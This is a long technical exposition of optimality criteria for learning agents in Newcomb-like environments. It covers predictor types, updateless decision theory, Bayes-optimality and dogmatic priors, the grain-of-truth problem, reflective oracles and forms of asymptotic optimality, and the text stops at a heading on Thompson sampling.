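# Optimality criteria for agents that learn in Newcomb-like environments

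## The setting: a learning agent whose policy is predicted

An optimality criterion for a learning agent is a rule for judging how well the agent does in an environment it did not know beforehand. Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, has several such criteria, but researchers designed most of them for environments that respond only to the agent's actions. In a Newcomb-like environment, what the agent receives also depends on its policy, meaning what it would do in various situations or how likely it would be to do it. Customers, competitors and other programs can make an agent's environment Newcomb-like by forming expectations about the agent.

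The name comes from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A person faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1 million or nothing. The person may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor examined the person and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected one-boxing. The contents can no longer change, and the person knows all of this, including how often the predictor is right.

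Two-boxing yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds, but it is mostly one-boxers who leave with a million. Causal decision theory scores an act by what it brings about, and it always recommends two-boxing. Evidential decision theory scores an act by what one should expect on learning that one has taken it, and it recommends one-boxing once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.5005. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) derives this threshold. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a 2009 survey of philosophers in which 31.4% favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing.

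Work on learning mostly avoids this dispute by scoring each policy on how much it earns, given that the predictor has responded to it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, call this ex ante policy optimisation, and it prescribes one-boxing. A committed two-boxer can accept that one-boxing earns more and still hold that leaving the $1,000 behind was a mistake, since the opaque box was already full. The policy-level score can also be read causally. The diagram of Newcomb's problem in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) has an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction, to allow for a predictor that measures things the decision theory affects, such as eye movements or neural activity.

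### Terms

The agent and its environment take turns. At each step the agent performs an act, such as taking one box, and gets back an observation and a numerical reward, such as 10 for the contents of the box. The history is the record of the steps so far. For example, "one-boxed and received 10, then two-boxed and received 5" is a history of two steps. A policy gives the probability of each act after every possible history, including histories that may never occur. An example is "one-box on the first round; after that, one-box with probability 0.9 if the last box was full and 0.2 if it was empty."

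Discounting makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9 per round, a reward of 10 three rounds from now counts as 10 × 0.9³, or about 7.3. The value of a policy in an environment is its expected total discounted reward. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) divides that total by the sum of the discount weights to give a weighted average reward per round. A policy that earns 10 every round then has value 10 under any discounting, and the values below are on this scale. The agent's prior is the probability it assigns to each possible environment before it has observed anything, for example 0.7 that a good predictor decides whether the box is filled and 0.3 that a coin toss does.

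In the general model of Leike and colleagues, an environment is a function from the history and the current act, but not the policy, to probabilities for the next observation and reward. Everitt and colleagues call this kind of model dualistic because the agent influences the environment only through its acts, and the environment has no other information about the agent. This assumption is accurate enough for a program playing chess.

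### Newcomb-like decision processes

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) adds the agent's policy as an input to the environment. Its motivating example is a self-driving car. Suppose that in an experiment the car picks at random, each day, between a careful and an aggressive style, and other drivers cannot tell which it has picked. The careful days presumably go better, with fewer accidents and slightly longer travel times. The maker then deploys the car widely and has it always drive carefully. Other drivers learn this and start cutting in. The same careful driving now works less well than it did in the experiment, because the policy behind it has changed.

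A Newcomb-like decision process, like the Markov decision process ordinarily used in reinforcement learning, consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of acts, a transition function T, a bounded reward function R and a discount factor. In a Newcomb-like decision process, however, T and R depend on the agent's policy π as well as on the state and the act. Both functions are defined even for acts that π never takes, so the model specifies the reward that an agent certain to one-box would get if it two-boxed. Policies depend only on the current state. A learning agent's policy changes from round to round, and each round's reward depends on the policy in that round.

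For Newcomb's problem Bell and colleagues use a single state and small payoffs, which will serve as the running example. One-boxing pays 10 if the opaque box is full and 0 if it is empty. Two-boxing pays 15 or 5. The box is full with probability p, where p is the agent's own probability of one-boxing. One-boxing therefore has an expected reward of 10p, and two-boxing has 15p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 10p. The agent does the one with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, so the value of the policy is

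$$V(p) = p \cdot 10p + (1-p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p.$$

Two-boxing yields 5 more than one-boxing at every fixed p, yet the best policy is to always one-box (p = 1), which has value 10, against 5 for always two-boxing. If p rises by 0.1, the agent gives up the sure 5 in one more round out of ten, which lowers its average reward by 0.5, but the box is also full in one more round out of ten, which raises its average reward by 1.

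In a Markov decision process, the best policy's value in each state equals the value of the best act available there. This is the Bellman optimality equation, and much of reinforcement learning builds on it. The equation fails here because the best policy has value 10 while two-boxing, given that policy, is worth 15. Algorithms that estimate the worth of acts and favour the highest estimate are therefore led away from the best policy (the section on ratifiability covers where they end up).

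Filling the box with probability p is a modelling choice. Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises, which Neal finds unmotivated. Neal credits the p rule to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and notes that under it the predictor's accuracy can fall as low as one half, which happens when the agent tosses a fair coin. A rule with a sharp threshold can leave the agent with no best policy. Suppose the box is full exactly when p is greater than 1/2. An agent with p = 0.51 then earns 12.45 on average, and one with p = 0.501 earns 12.495. The average approaches 12.5 as p falls towards 1/2, but no policy reaches it. Bell and colleagues mostly avoid such cases by requiring T and R to vary continuously with the policy, which guarantees that some policy is optimal. They consider this realistic, since a predictor that estimates act probabilities by sampling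 the agent's behaviour will respond to them continuously.

### Four kinds of predictor

People use the word "predictor" for several mechanisms, some of which are harder to learn about than others. The four below each use the payoffs of the running example.

| Predictor | When the opaque box is full | Does an ordinary action-based model fit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act-matching | when the agent one-boxes in this very round | yes |
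| Probability-reading | with probability p, the agent's current chance of one-boxing | no |
| Counterfactual-reading | with the probability that the agent would one-box on seeing a full box | no |
| Record-based | when the agent one-boxed in the previous round | yes, if the state includes the previous act |

With an act-matching predictor, one-boxing yields 10 and two-boxing yields 5, whatever the policy. We can treat the act as if it filled the box, even though the box was filled earlier, because a learner observes only which rewards accompany which acts, and those frequencies are the same either way. Everitt and colleagues object that Newcomb's problem has no proper formalisation in a dualistic model, because the model requires a probability of a full box for each act but does not specify whether this probability should be causal or conditional. A learner that tries both acts and averages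 the rewards for each uses the conditional probability by default. If the predictor is right only with probability R, one-boxing yields 10R on average and two-boxing yields 15 − 10R, so one-boxing is better when R exceeds 0.75. This threshold is much higher than Neal's 0.5005 because the guaranteed reward is half the size of the prize here, but only a thousandth of it in Neal's version.

The running example uses the probability-reading predictor. Under the act-matching predictor, a policy that one-boxes with constant probability p is worth 10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 5p, the same as in the running example. But at any fixed p, two-boxing earns 5 less than one-boxing under the act-matching predictor and 5 more under the probability-reading one. An ordinary model must assign one-boxing a single expected reward, whereas in the running example that reward is 10p and so changes with the policy. With the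 right constant, an ordinary model fits the data perfectly as long as p stays fixed, but it goes wrong when the agent uses it to decide whether to change p.

The ordinary model applies again if we treat the agent's choice of p as the act. Each p then has a fixed expected reward, and the learner only has to find the best one. Bell and colleagues point to earlier work on learners of this type, which converge to the best of the policies they consider. The drawback is the number of candidates, since two acts and n situations already give 2ⁿ deterministic policies.

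Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested an agent that scores whole policies against a noisy predictor. If a policy one-boxes with probability p, a predictor of accuracy α predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), which is p when the predictor is perfect and 1/2 when it is guessing at random. With 10 in the opaque box and 1 in the transparent one, one-boxing is optimal above α = 0.55, and the agent switched at that threshold. (With the payoffs of the running example, the switch comes at 0.75, as with the act-matching predictor.) The agent was given the accuracy and the payoffs from the start, so the result is evidence about how it chooses a policy but not about how it learns.

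Counterfactual-reading predictors appear in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent sees the contents of both boxes before choosing. Its policy has two entries, the probability of one-boxing on seeing a full box and the probability of one-boxing on seeing an empty one. If the predictor fills the box with probability equal to the first entry, an agent that would one-box on seeing a full box gets 10 every round, while one that would take both finds the box empty and gets 5. In an ordinary environment, the chance of seeing a full box would be the same for every policy, because the agent sees the box before it chooses. A Newcomb-like decision process can make that chance depend on the policy, because T receives the whole policy, including the entries for states the agent is not in.

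Neal complains that transparent versions are not entirely coherent, because someone who one-boxes on seeing an empty box and two-boxes on seeing a full one makes every prediction false. This problem goes away if the predictor decides whether to fill the box based only on what the agent would do on seeing it full, since the rule then gives an answer for every policy. But learning is still difficult, because an agent that would take both boxes on seeing a full one only ever sees an empty one, and so never experiences the situation that decides its reward. Counterfactual mugging has a similar structure. A predictor tosses a coin and asks for a payment if it lands one way. If it lands the other way, the predictor gives a prize only to agents that would have paid. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* treats both as problems that an agent meets repeatedly, which they need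 to be for learning to make sense.

A record-based predictor needs no access to the policy. If the box is full exactly when the agent one-boxed last time, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process with two states, "full" and "empty". One-boxing gives up 5 now and gains 10 in the next round, so it is worth doing when the discount factor is above 1/2. Against a probability-reading predictor, by contrast, one-boxing is best under any discounting. For an agent that one-boxes at a constant rate p, the long-run average reward against the record-based predictor is again 5 + 5p. Real cases can combine both kinds of prediction. The drivers around the self-driving car, for example, may have met such cars before and may also have read about how they behave.

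### Updating and updateless agents

The transparent version also shows the difference between two ways of using observations. An updating agent revises its probabilities after each observation and then picks the act that looks best. If it saw a full box, it would compare 15 for taking both boxes with 10 for taking one, and take both. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty, so the agent gets 5. An updateless agent compares policies before it looks and finds that one-boxing on a full box is worth 10 per round. It follows that policy when it sees a full box, even though taking both would then yield 5 more.

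Updateless agents can still learn, because a policy chosen in advance may prescribe different acts after different histories. In ordinary environments, the best such policy does what an updating agent with the same prior and a consistent way of discounting would do, at least after histories the prior does not rule out. Updateless and updating agents can act differently when the environment responds to the policy. The first formal version described in *Updateless Decision Theory* chose the single act with the best expected result, without conditioning the expectation on its observations. Wei Dai noticed that such an agent sometimes fails to coordinate with itself across situations, and the later version chooses a whole policy and acts on it.

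Everitt and colleagues show how updating can put an agent at a disadvantage in two variants of Newcomb's problem. In one, the agent can look into the opaque box before choosing. Their evidential agents decline, because after looking they would take both boxes. In the other, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that requires it to pay $2,000 if it takes both boxes. Their causal agent signs if it can do so before the prediction. An updateless agent doesn't need the contract and has no reason to avoid looking.

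### What a standard has to settle

Nothing so far defines when an agent has learned well. Leike and colleagues remark that the meaning of optimality is not obvious for an agent that does not know its environment. Every standard in the literature depends on four choices, and many disagreements between standards arise because they differ on one of these choices.

An optimality criterion depends on which environments the agent might face. Suppose it might face either the probability-reading predictor, which fills the box with probability p, the agent's probability of one-boxing, or a reversed version that fills it with probability 1 − p. Against the reversed version, always two-boxing earns 15 per round and always one-boxing earns nothing. No agent can play correctly against both from the first round, so a criterion must either give the agent time to learn which predictor it faces or weight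 the two by a prior. Leike and colleagues assume that the true environment belongs to a countable class the agent starts with, but that class cannot include either predictor.

A standard must also specify what the agent is compared with. This might be the best policy for someone who knew the environment, the best policy from a short list, or the best single act repeated forever. An agent can do as well as the best repeated act and still do much worse than the best policy for someone who knew the environment.

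Comparing an agent's reward with what it would have earned by acting differently requires holding something fixed, and in Newcomb-like environments the choice of what to hold fixed can reverse the result. Suppose an agent one-boxes for 100 rounds against the probability-reading predictor and collects 1,000. If the boxes stay as they were, all full, two-boxing would have earned 1,500, so the agent seems to have lost 500. If the predictor responds to the change, two-boxing would have earned only 500.

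The remaining choice is which limit to take. A standard may keep the discount factor fixed and evaluate the agent's behavior after a very long time. An agent that two-boxes for 1,000 rounds and one-boxes from then on meets this standard, although with a discount factor of 0.99 those 1,000 rounds carry more than 99.99% of the total weight. Alternatively, a standard may let the discount factor approach 1, or let the horizon grow, so that a learning period of any fixed length carries a shrinking share of the total weight.

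## Bayes-optimality with respect to a prior

A policy is Bayes-optimal if no other policy has a higher value on average over the environments the agent considers possible, where each environment counts in proportion to its prior probability. With w(ν) for the prior probability of environment ν, and V_ν(π) for the value of policy π in that environment, a Bayes-optimal policy maximises

$$\sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\, V_\nu(\pi).$$

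The definition also works for environments that respond to the policy. Suppose an agent will play one round with the payoffs of the running example, and assigns probability 0.7 to the probability-reading predictor and 0.3 to a fair coin toss that decides whether the box is full. One-boxing with probability p has expected payoff 5 + 5p against the predictor and 10 − 5p against the coin. The weighted average is 6.5 + 2p, so the agent should always one-box, for an expected payoff of 8.5. If it assigned the predictor a probability below 1/2, it should always two-box.

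Over several rounds, a Bayes-optimal policy also accounts for what the agent will learn. Suppose the probability-reading predictor and its reversed version, which fills the box with probability 1 − p, are equally likely. Two-boxing with certainty in the first round earns 5 or 15, an average of 10, and the agent can tell from the reward which predictor it faces. The best policy starts by two-boxing, then switches to one-boxing if the box was empty and keeps two-boxing if it was full. An agent that chose by tossing a fair coin in the first round would learn nothing, because both predictors would fill the box half the time.

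### Choosing before and after the evidence

Updateless and updating agents with the same prior behave alike in ordinary environments because the probability of a history is the product of the policy's probabilities for its acts and the environment's probabilities for its observations. The policy's factor is the same for every environment, so it cancels out when the agent updates its prior. What the policy prescribes after a given history affects only later rewards, not the probability of that history, so the agent can improve its behaviour after one history without losing anything in the histories that exclude it. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) also observe, in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, that maximising value after different histories involves no conflict.

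This argument fails when the environment responds to the policy. What the agent would do after one history can then change the rewards in another, so a change that improves the first may lose more reward in the second than it gains.

Counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009 according to the *Timeline of decision theory*, isolates this conflict in a single decision. In his post *Counterfactual Mugging*, a reliable and honest predictor called Omega asks for $100 if a fair coin lands tails, and on heads gives $10,000 to an agent that would have paid. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

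$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 10{,}000 - \tfrac{1}{2}\times 100 = 4{,}950,$$

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the agent has seen tails, its probability for heads is zero, so paying is worth −100 and refusing is still worth 0.

The result does not require a fair coin or a perfect predictor. With a perfect predictor, paying is the better policy in advance whenever the prior probability of heads exceeds 1/101. With a fair coin and an Omega that predicts correctly with probability α, paying is worth 5,000α − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − α), so paying is better when α exceeds 0.505.

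*Updateless Decision Theory* notes that agents following causal or evidential decision theory refuse to pay when Omega asks, although they would see the value of agreeing beforehand, so they have an incentive to modify themselves before the toss. An updating agent can reply that paying after tails gains it nothing, and that everyone involved knows this. An Alignment Forum entry on updateless theories describes the disagreement as one about which problems are fair. Updateless theories count a problem as fair if the payoff depends on what the agent would do given any observation. Comparable theories that update require the payoff to depend only on what the agent does given the observations it actually gets, and counterfactual mugging violates that condition.

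Updateless decision theory is Bayes-optimality with the whole policy chosen in advance. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes it as a calculation that the agent completes before it looks at any input. For every mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

$$EU(f) = \sum_{E} M(f,E)\,U(E),$$

where M(f, E) is the probability that events take the course E if the agent implements f, and U(E) is the utility of that course. The agent picks the mapping with the highest total and, on receiving its input, looks up the output. If M averages over environments by the prior, and U adds up discounted rewards, this is the weighted sum at the start of the section. The formula takes M as given, so an agent that follows it is only as good as its prior and its account of how events depend on the policy.

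### Unlucky priors

The best-known attempt to specify a prior for an agent that knows nothing about its environment is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI has a universal prior, which gives every computable environment positive probability and usually favours environments with short programs. A program's length depends on the programming language, or formally on the choice of universal Turing machine. For pure prediction of computable sequences, this choice hardly matters, because it changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that it can matter greatly for an agent that acts.

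The main construction is the dogmatic prior. It is built from any computable policy π, any universal prior ξ, and a small number ε, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In one environment, everything happens exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but the reward is 0 forever after the first departure. The dogmatic prior gives this zero-reward environment weight 1/2 and ξ weight ε/2, and the mixture is still a universal prior. While the agent follows π, both parts predict the same observations, so no evidence can shift their relative weights, and the zero-reward environment keeps a probability of 1/(1 + ε). Departing from π is therefore worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε, so the agent follows π as long as ξ predicts an average reward above ε for following it.

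The same trick works in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a prior gives probability 10/11 to an environment that pays 5 per round for two-boxing but nothing ever again once the agent one-boxes, and 1/11 to the probability-reading predictor. Always two-boxing earns 5 per round in either case. Always one-boxing earns 10 per round with the predictor and nothing otherwise, for an expected reward of 10/11 per round. The Bayes-optimal policy is therefore to two-box forever. If the predictor is real, the agent earns half of what it could, and it never sees evidence that would change its mind, because two-boxing yields an empty box and a reward of 5 in both environments.

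Leike and Hutter give a similar example from prediction, where the agent gets a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. A dogmatic prior can make the agent follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, although random guessing would get half of them right. But they note that Bayes-optimal policies do converge to the best possible behaviour in Markov decision processes where the agent can always recover from its mistakes and looks ever further ahead.

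They also construct an indifference prior for an agent that lives for a fixed number of steps and has two acts. Every program in it starts with one random bit per step, which determines whether the two acts swap their effects at that step. Averaged over these bits, rewards do not depend on the acts, so every policy is Bayes-optimal. This prior is quite artificial, since even its shortest program has more bits than the agent's life has steps, and the result no longer holds if the same prior is used for an agent that lives longer.

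It is harder to dismiss the dogmatic prior as unnatural. Requiring the programming language behind a prior to be easy to translate to and from a standard one would not rule out a simple dogma. Simulating the standard machine on the dogmatic one takes at most about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. Simulating the dogmatic machine on the standard one takes roughly as many bits as a description of π, ε and the standard machine, so a simple dogma adds few. The requirement also doesn't specify which language should count as standard.

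### Pareto optimality

A natural way to avoid the dependence on a prior is to require only Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an earlier exposition of AIXI, treats Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal, and AIXI meets it.

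Leike and Hutter prove that every other policy is Pareto optimal too, if the class contains all computable environments. If a rival could dominate a policy π, the two would first act differently after some history that both can reach. Some computable environment reproduces this history, then gives reward 1 for ever if the agent takes π's next action and 0 for ever otherwise. π beats the rival in that environment, so no policy dominates π, even if π does nothing. Adding Newcomb-like environments to the class does not change this, because a dominating policy would still have to do at least as well as π in every environment, including the one just described.

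Pareto optimality can still exclude some policies when the class contains only two or three environments. For example, if the agent faces either the probability-reading predictor or an act-matching one, always one-boxing earns 10 per round against both and always two-boxing earns 5, so Pareto optimality rules out always two-boxing. It rules out fewer policies as the class grows, which is a drawback for a criterion meant for agents that know very little.

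### The subjectivist reply

A subjectivist about probability can accept all of these theorems and deny that they count against Bayes-optimality. A critic can call the dogmatic agent's prior bad only by appealing to another prior or to knowledge of the true environment, and the agent has only its own prior. The agent acts sensibly given its beliefs, since anyone who thought that one-boxing a single time had a 10/11 probability of ending all future reward would be wise to avoid it. Leike and Hutter themselves conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of universal machine.

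The reply defends Bayes-optimality as advice to an agent that already has beliefs. It is less useful to someone who has to choose a prior for a machine, or who wants to know whether the machine has learned anything. Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy there is a universal prior under which its value is within ε of optimal. So we learn very little about what an agent will do from the fact that it is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior.

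An unlucky prior can do even more harm to an updateless agent, which still gives weight to possibilities that its observations have ruled out if its policy affects the rewards in them. Suppose Omega's coin has tails on both sides, but the agent's prior gave heads a probability of 2%. The agent pays $100 after tails because 0.02 × 10,000 = 200 exceeds 0.98 × 100 = 98, even though the prize was never available. If Omega repeatedly made the same offer based on that one toss, the agent would keep paying (a later section covers conditions that might prevent this).

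### The grain-of-truth problem

A prior can also fail by leaving out the true environment. If the prior gives the true environment positive probability, Blackwell and Dubins's 1962 theorem guarantees that the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities along the history it actually experiences. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that the theorem does not require a stationary environment, so the environment may contain other learning agents.

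Finding a prior that contains such an environment is difficult. If a predictor reasons about the agent, the agent's prior must include that predictor. But the predictor's behaviour depends on the agent's policy, which depends on the agent's prior. Meulemans and colleagues illustrate this circularity with two players who each have a list of policies the other might follow. Player 1's best policy, given its list, may be missing from player 2's list. Adding it there changes player 2's beliefs and may change player 2's best policy, which may then be missing from player 1's list. Adding that policy to player 1's list can in turn change player 1's best policy.

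Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that Bayes-optimal players in an infinitely repeated game come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium if each gives the others' actual policies positive probability (a "grain of truth"). In a Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is a best reply to the others' policies, and in an ε-Nash equilibrium no player could gain more than ε by switching.

For a long time, only small examples of suitable lists were known. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The list contains the policies that cooperate until some fixed time, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. Whatever probabilities a player gives to the policies on this list, its own best policy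 is also on the list. This stops being true if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

### Reflective oracles

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein obtain a large class using a reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano had introduced the year before. A program can ask the oracle whether some randomised program, which may itself consult the oracle, outputs 1 on a given input with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

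This last provision prevents a paradox. An agent could ask the oracle whether it is more likely than not to one-box, and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes with probability 1/2, the agent one-boxes with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly at that probability.

The class then consists of all environments that a randomised program with access to the oracle can compute. It includes Bayesian averages over the class, and any computable environment that contains other Bayesian agents with priors over the class. A program with access to the oracle can also compute a Bayes-optimal policy. To choose between two acts with values V₁ and V₂ (scaled between 0 and 1), the agent considers a program that outputs 1 with probability (V₁ − V₂ + 1)/2. It asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds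 1/2, and takes the first act if the answer is yes. When the values are equal, the oracle may randomise, but either act is then optimal.

No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein prove that one is limit-computable, which means that a program can produce estimates that converge to the right answers, though we cannot tell at any given moment how close they are. Their construction covers two acts; Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, extend it to any finite number. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains the proofs of the earlier results on several agents. What these works establish depends on how much the players know:

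| What the players know | How they choose | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The game and one another's policies | Each plays a best reply | A Nash equilibrium exists within the class, and it prescribes best replies even after histories that never occur |
| A repeated game, but not the others' policies | Bayes-optimally, with a prior that covers the class | Play eventually comes close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium |
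| Neither the game nor the policies | By any asymptotically optimal policy in the class, such as Thompson sampling | The probability that each player is within ε of its best reply approaches 1 |
| Neither the game nor the policies | Bayes-optimally | No general guarantee |

The 2016 paper says that the result for known repeated games follows immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Wyeth and colleagues write that the paper neither fully formulated this case nor proved it correctly, and they supply the proof. They construct a policy in the class that, for each member of the class, gives every course of play at least a fixed fraction of the probability that member gives it. A player who expects its opponents to follow this policy has a grain of truth about whatever they actually do, and the player's best reply is also in the class. The 2016 paper also claimed that all players must know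 that the others are Bayesian, but this is unnecessary.

Dogmatic priors are also why Bayes-optimal players lack the guarantee in unknown games. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein give an example with matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. With certain dogmatic priors, the first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the second always shows heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds. Either player could win every round by changing its policy, but its prior leads it to expect a worse result if it does. Both priors contain the truth, so a grain of truth is not enough for the guarantee.

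These equilibria also differ from policy-level optimality in Newcomb's problem. A best reply takes the other players' policies as given, and in the formal model a player's environment does not depend on its own policy. An agent that has learned exactly how likely the predictor is to fill the box will therefore still two-box in a single round, since this yields 5 more at any fixed probability, and an accurate predictor will leave the box empty. In a repeated game, a sufficiently patient agent may have a reason to one-box if the predictor's later behaviour depends on what the agent does now. Solving the grain-of-truth problem gives the agent accurate beliefs about the predictor, but in equilibrium it can still earn only 5, while the best policy earns 10.

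### Agents that predict their own acts

Meulemans and colleagues describe embedded Bayesian agents, which have a prior over "universes" that each specify both the environment and the agent. Such an agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and either can be evidence about the other. This is useful when the agent resembles others in its environment, for example because they are AI systems derived from the same base model. If the agent cooperates, it should then expect similar agents in a similar situation to cooperate too.

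The agents choose their actions using evidential decision theory. In a prisoner's dilemma between identical copies, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. An embedded agent that recognises its opponent as a copy expects it to make the same choice, so it cooperates, and both do better than if both defected. For the same reason, it should one-box against a predictor if it believes the prediction will match its action.

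Meulemans and colleagues argue that these correlations follow from a preference for simple hypotheses. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because part of the program can describe both. They prove that a universal prior of this type always contains some mutual information between the agent's policy and its environment, though this does not ensure that the amount is right.

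Embedded agents also face the grain-of-truth problem, because the universes they have beliefs about must contain agents with beliefs about universes. Meulemans and colleagues replace the reflective oracle with a Reflective Universal Inductor, which they prove exists. This predictor can reason consistently about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. Given a grain of truth, embedded Bayesian agents converge to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is a best response according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. Under further conditions, they approach an embedded equilibrium, in which the policies are best responses given the true correlations.

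The subjective version is a fairly weak standard. Convergence of beliefs applies to what the agent sees while following its policy, and need not correct a mistaken belief about what an untried act would indicate. An agent that wrongly expects its copy to defect no matter what the agent does could keep defecting and never test that belief.

Embedded Bayesian agents also update on what they observe, so they should still refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. Before the toss, learning that it would pay on tails would be good news to such an agent, because it would then be more likely to receive $10,000 on heads. After seeing tails, the agent can no longer receive the $10,000, so paying would only lose it $100.

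## Asymptotic optimality

An agent is asymptotically optimal if, after enough time, it does about as well from then on as it could if it knew the environment, regardless of what it lost while learning. It must do this in every environment of a given class, not just on average, so acting sensibly on an unlucky prior is not enough.

Let μ be the true environment and h_t the history before step t. V_μ(π | h_t) is the value of continuing with policy π from there, with the discount weights rescaled to add up to 1 again. (Without rescaling, discounting alone would shrink every difference to zero.) V*_μ(h_t) is the highest value that any continuation could have. The standard is about the gap between the two:

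$$\Delta_t = V^*_\mu(h_t) - V_\mu(\pi \mid h_t).$$

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define a strong and a weak form, and Leike and colleagues add a form in mean.

| Form | Condition | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | $\Delta_t \to 0$ with probability 1 | The agent's future value approaches the best achievable value. |
| Weak | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Delta_t \to 0$ with probability 1 | The average gap over the agent's life so far vanishes, though large gaps may recur ever more rarely. |
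| In mean | $\mathbb{E}[\Delta_t] \to 0$ | The expected gap vanishes, so a large gap at step t becomes ever less likely. |

The strong form implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other. Suppose an agent faces the act-matching predictor, with which one-boxing earns 10 and two-boxing earns 5, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the agent two-boxes in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and one-boxes otherwise, it has a gap of at least 0.5 in each of those rounds and meets only the weak form. A second agent divides its rounds into stages, each twice as long as the last, and two-boxes throughout the nth stage with probability 1/n. It meets the form in mean. But it almost surely two-boxes throughout infinitely many stages, and each of these raises the average gap to about 2.5 or more, so it fails the weak form.

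An agent that two-boxes in round t with probability 1/t, independently in each round, meets all three criteria. It also two-boxes infinitely often, but the value averages over its future random choices, so the gap before round 1,000 is less than 0.005.

None of the forms of asymptotic optimality penalises an agent for ruining its own prospects, as long as it makes the best of the options it has left (see the section on irreversible traps).

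### How much exploration the standard requires

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in the class of all computable deterministic environments if the discount function is also computable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* emphasises that this result holds only for deterministic policies.

The proof starts with an environment where "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop choosing "down" for stretches that carry a quarter of the remaining discount weight (three steps at a discount factor of 0.9). A second environment is identical up to that point, but after one more such stretch, every later "down" gives a reward of 1. The policy never chooses "down" for that long again, so it gets the same rewards in both environments, and its value stays at or below 1/2 when at least 3/4 is available.

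The weak form lets an agent keep exploring, but whether any policy can meet it depends on the effective horizon, the number of steps ahead that carry nearly all of the discount weight. With a constant discount factor, this horizon stays the same. At 0.9, for example, the next 44 steps always carry 99% of the weight.

For constant discount factors, Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal policy. The agent goes through a list of all environments in the class, takes the first one that fits its history as its model, and usually does what is best in that model. At each step t, with probability 1/t, it starts a burst of random actions that lasts log t steps. Bursts keep occurring forever because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, but on average they take up only about 100 of the first million steps.

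The bursts eventually become longer than any fixed horizon. If the model kept the agent from doing well for a lasting share of the time, infinitely many bursts would start at such moments. In each of them, the random acts would have the same small chance of following the truly best policy for a whole horizon, which would refute the model. With probability 1, one of the bursts would therefore refute it. The true environment is on the list, so the agent changes its model only finitely often.

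This schedule fails if the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. Suppose step k has discount weight 1/(k(k+1)). At step t, half of the remaining weight falls on the next t steps. A reward that takes t steps of exploration to reach can still be worth finding, but an agent that explores from step t to step 2t has spent half of its steps so far exploring. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal under this discount function.

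Lattimore and Hutter also show that no computable deterministic policy is weakly optimal, under any discount function. Some environment in the class runs a copy of the policy and gives reward 1 for every act except the one the copy would choose, so the policy always gets 0. This environment contains a predictor but isn't Newcomb-like, because the copy is a fixed program. The rewards therefore depend only on the history and the act, and an agent with a different policy could get them. Lattimore and Hutter think that the world is not usually this adversarial, but they warn of an unbounded arms race in complexity if the environment is also a learner.

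### Thompson sampling

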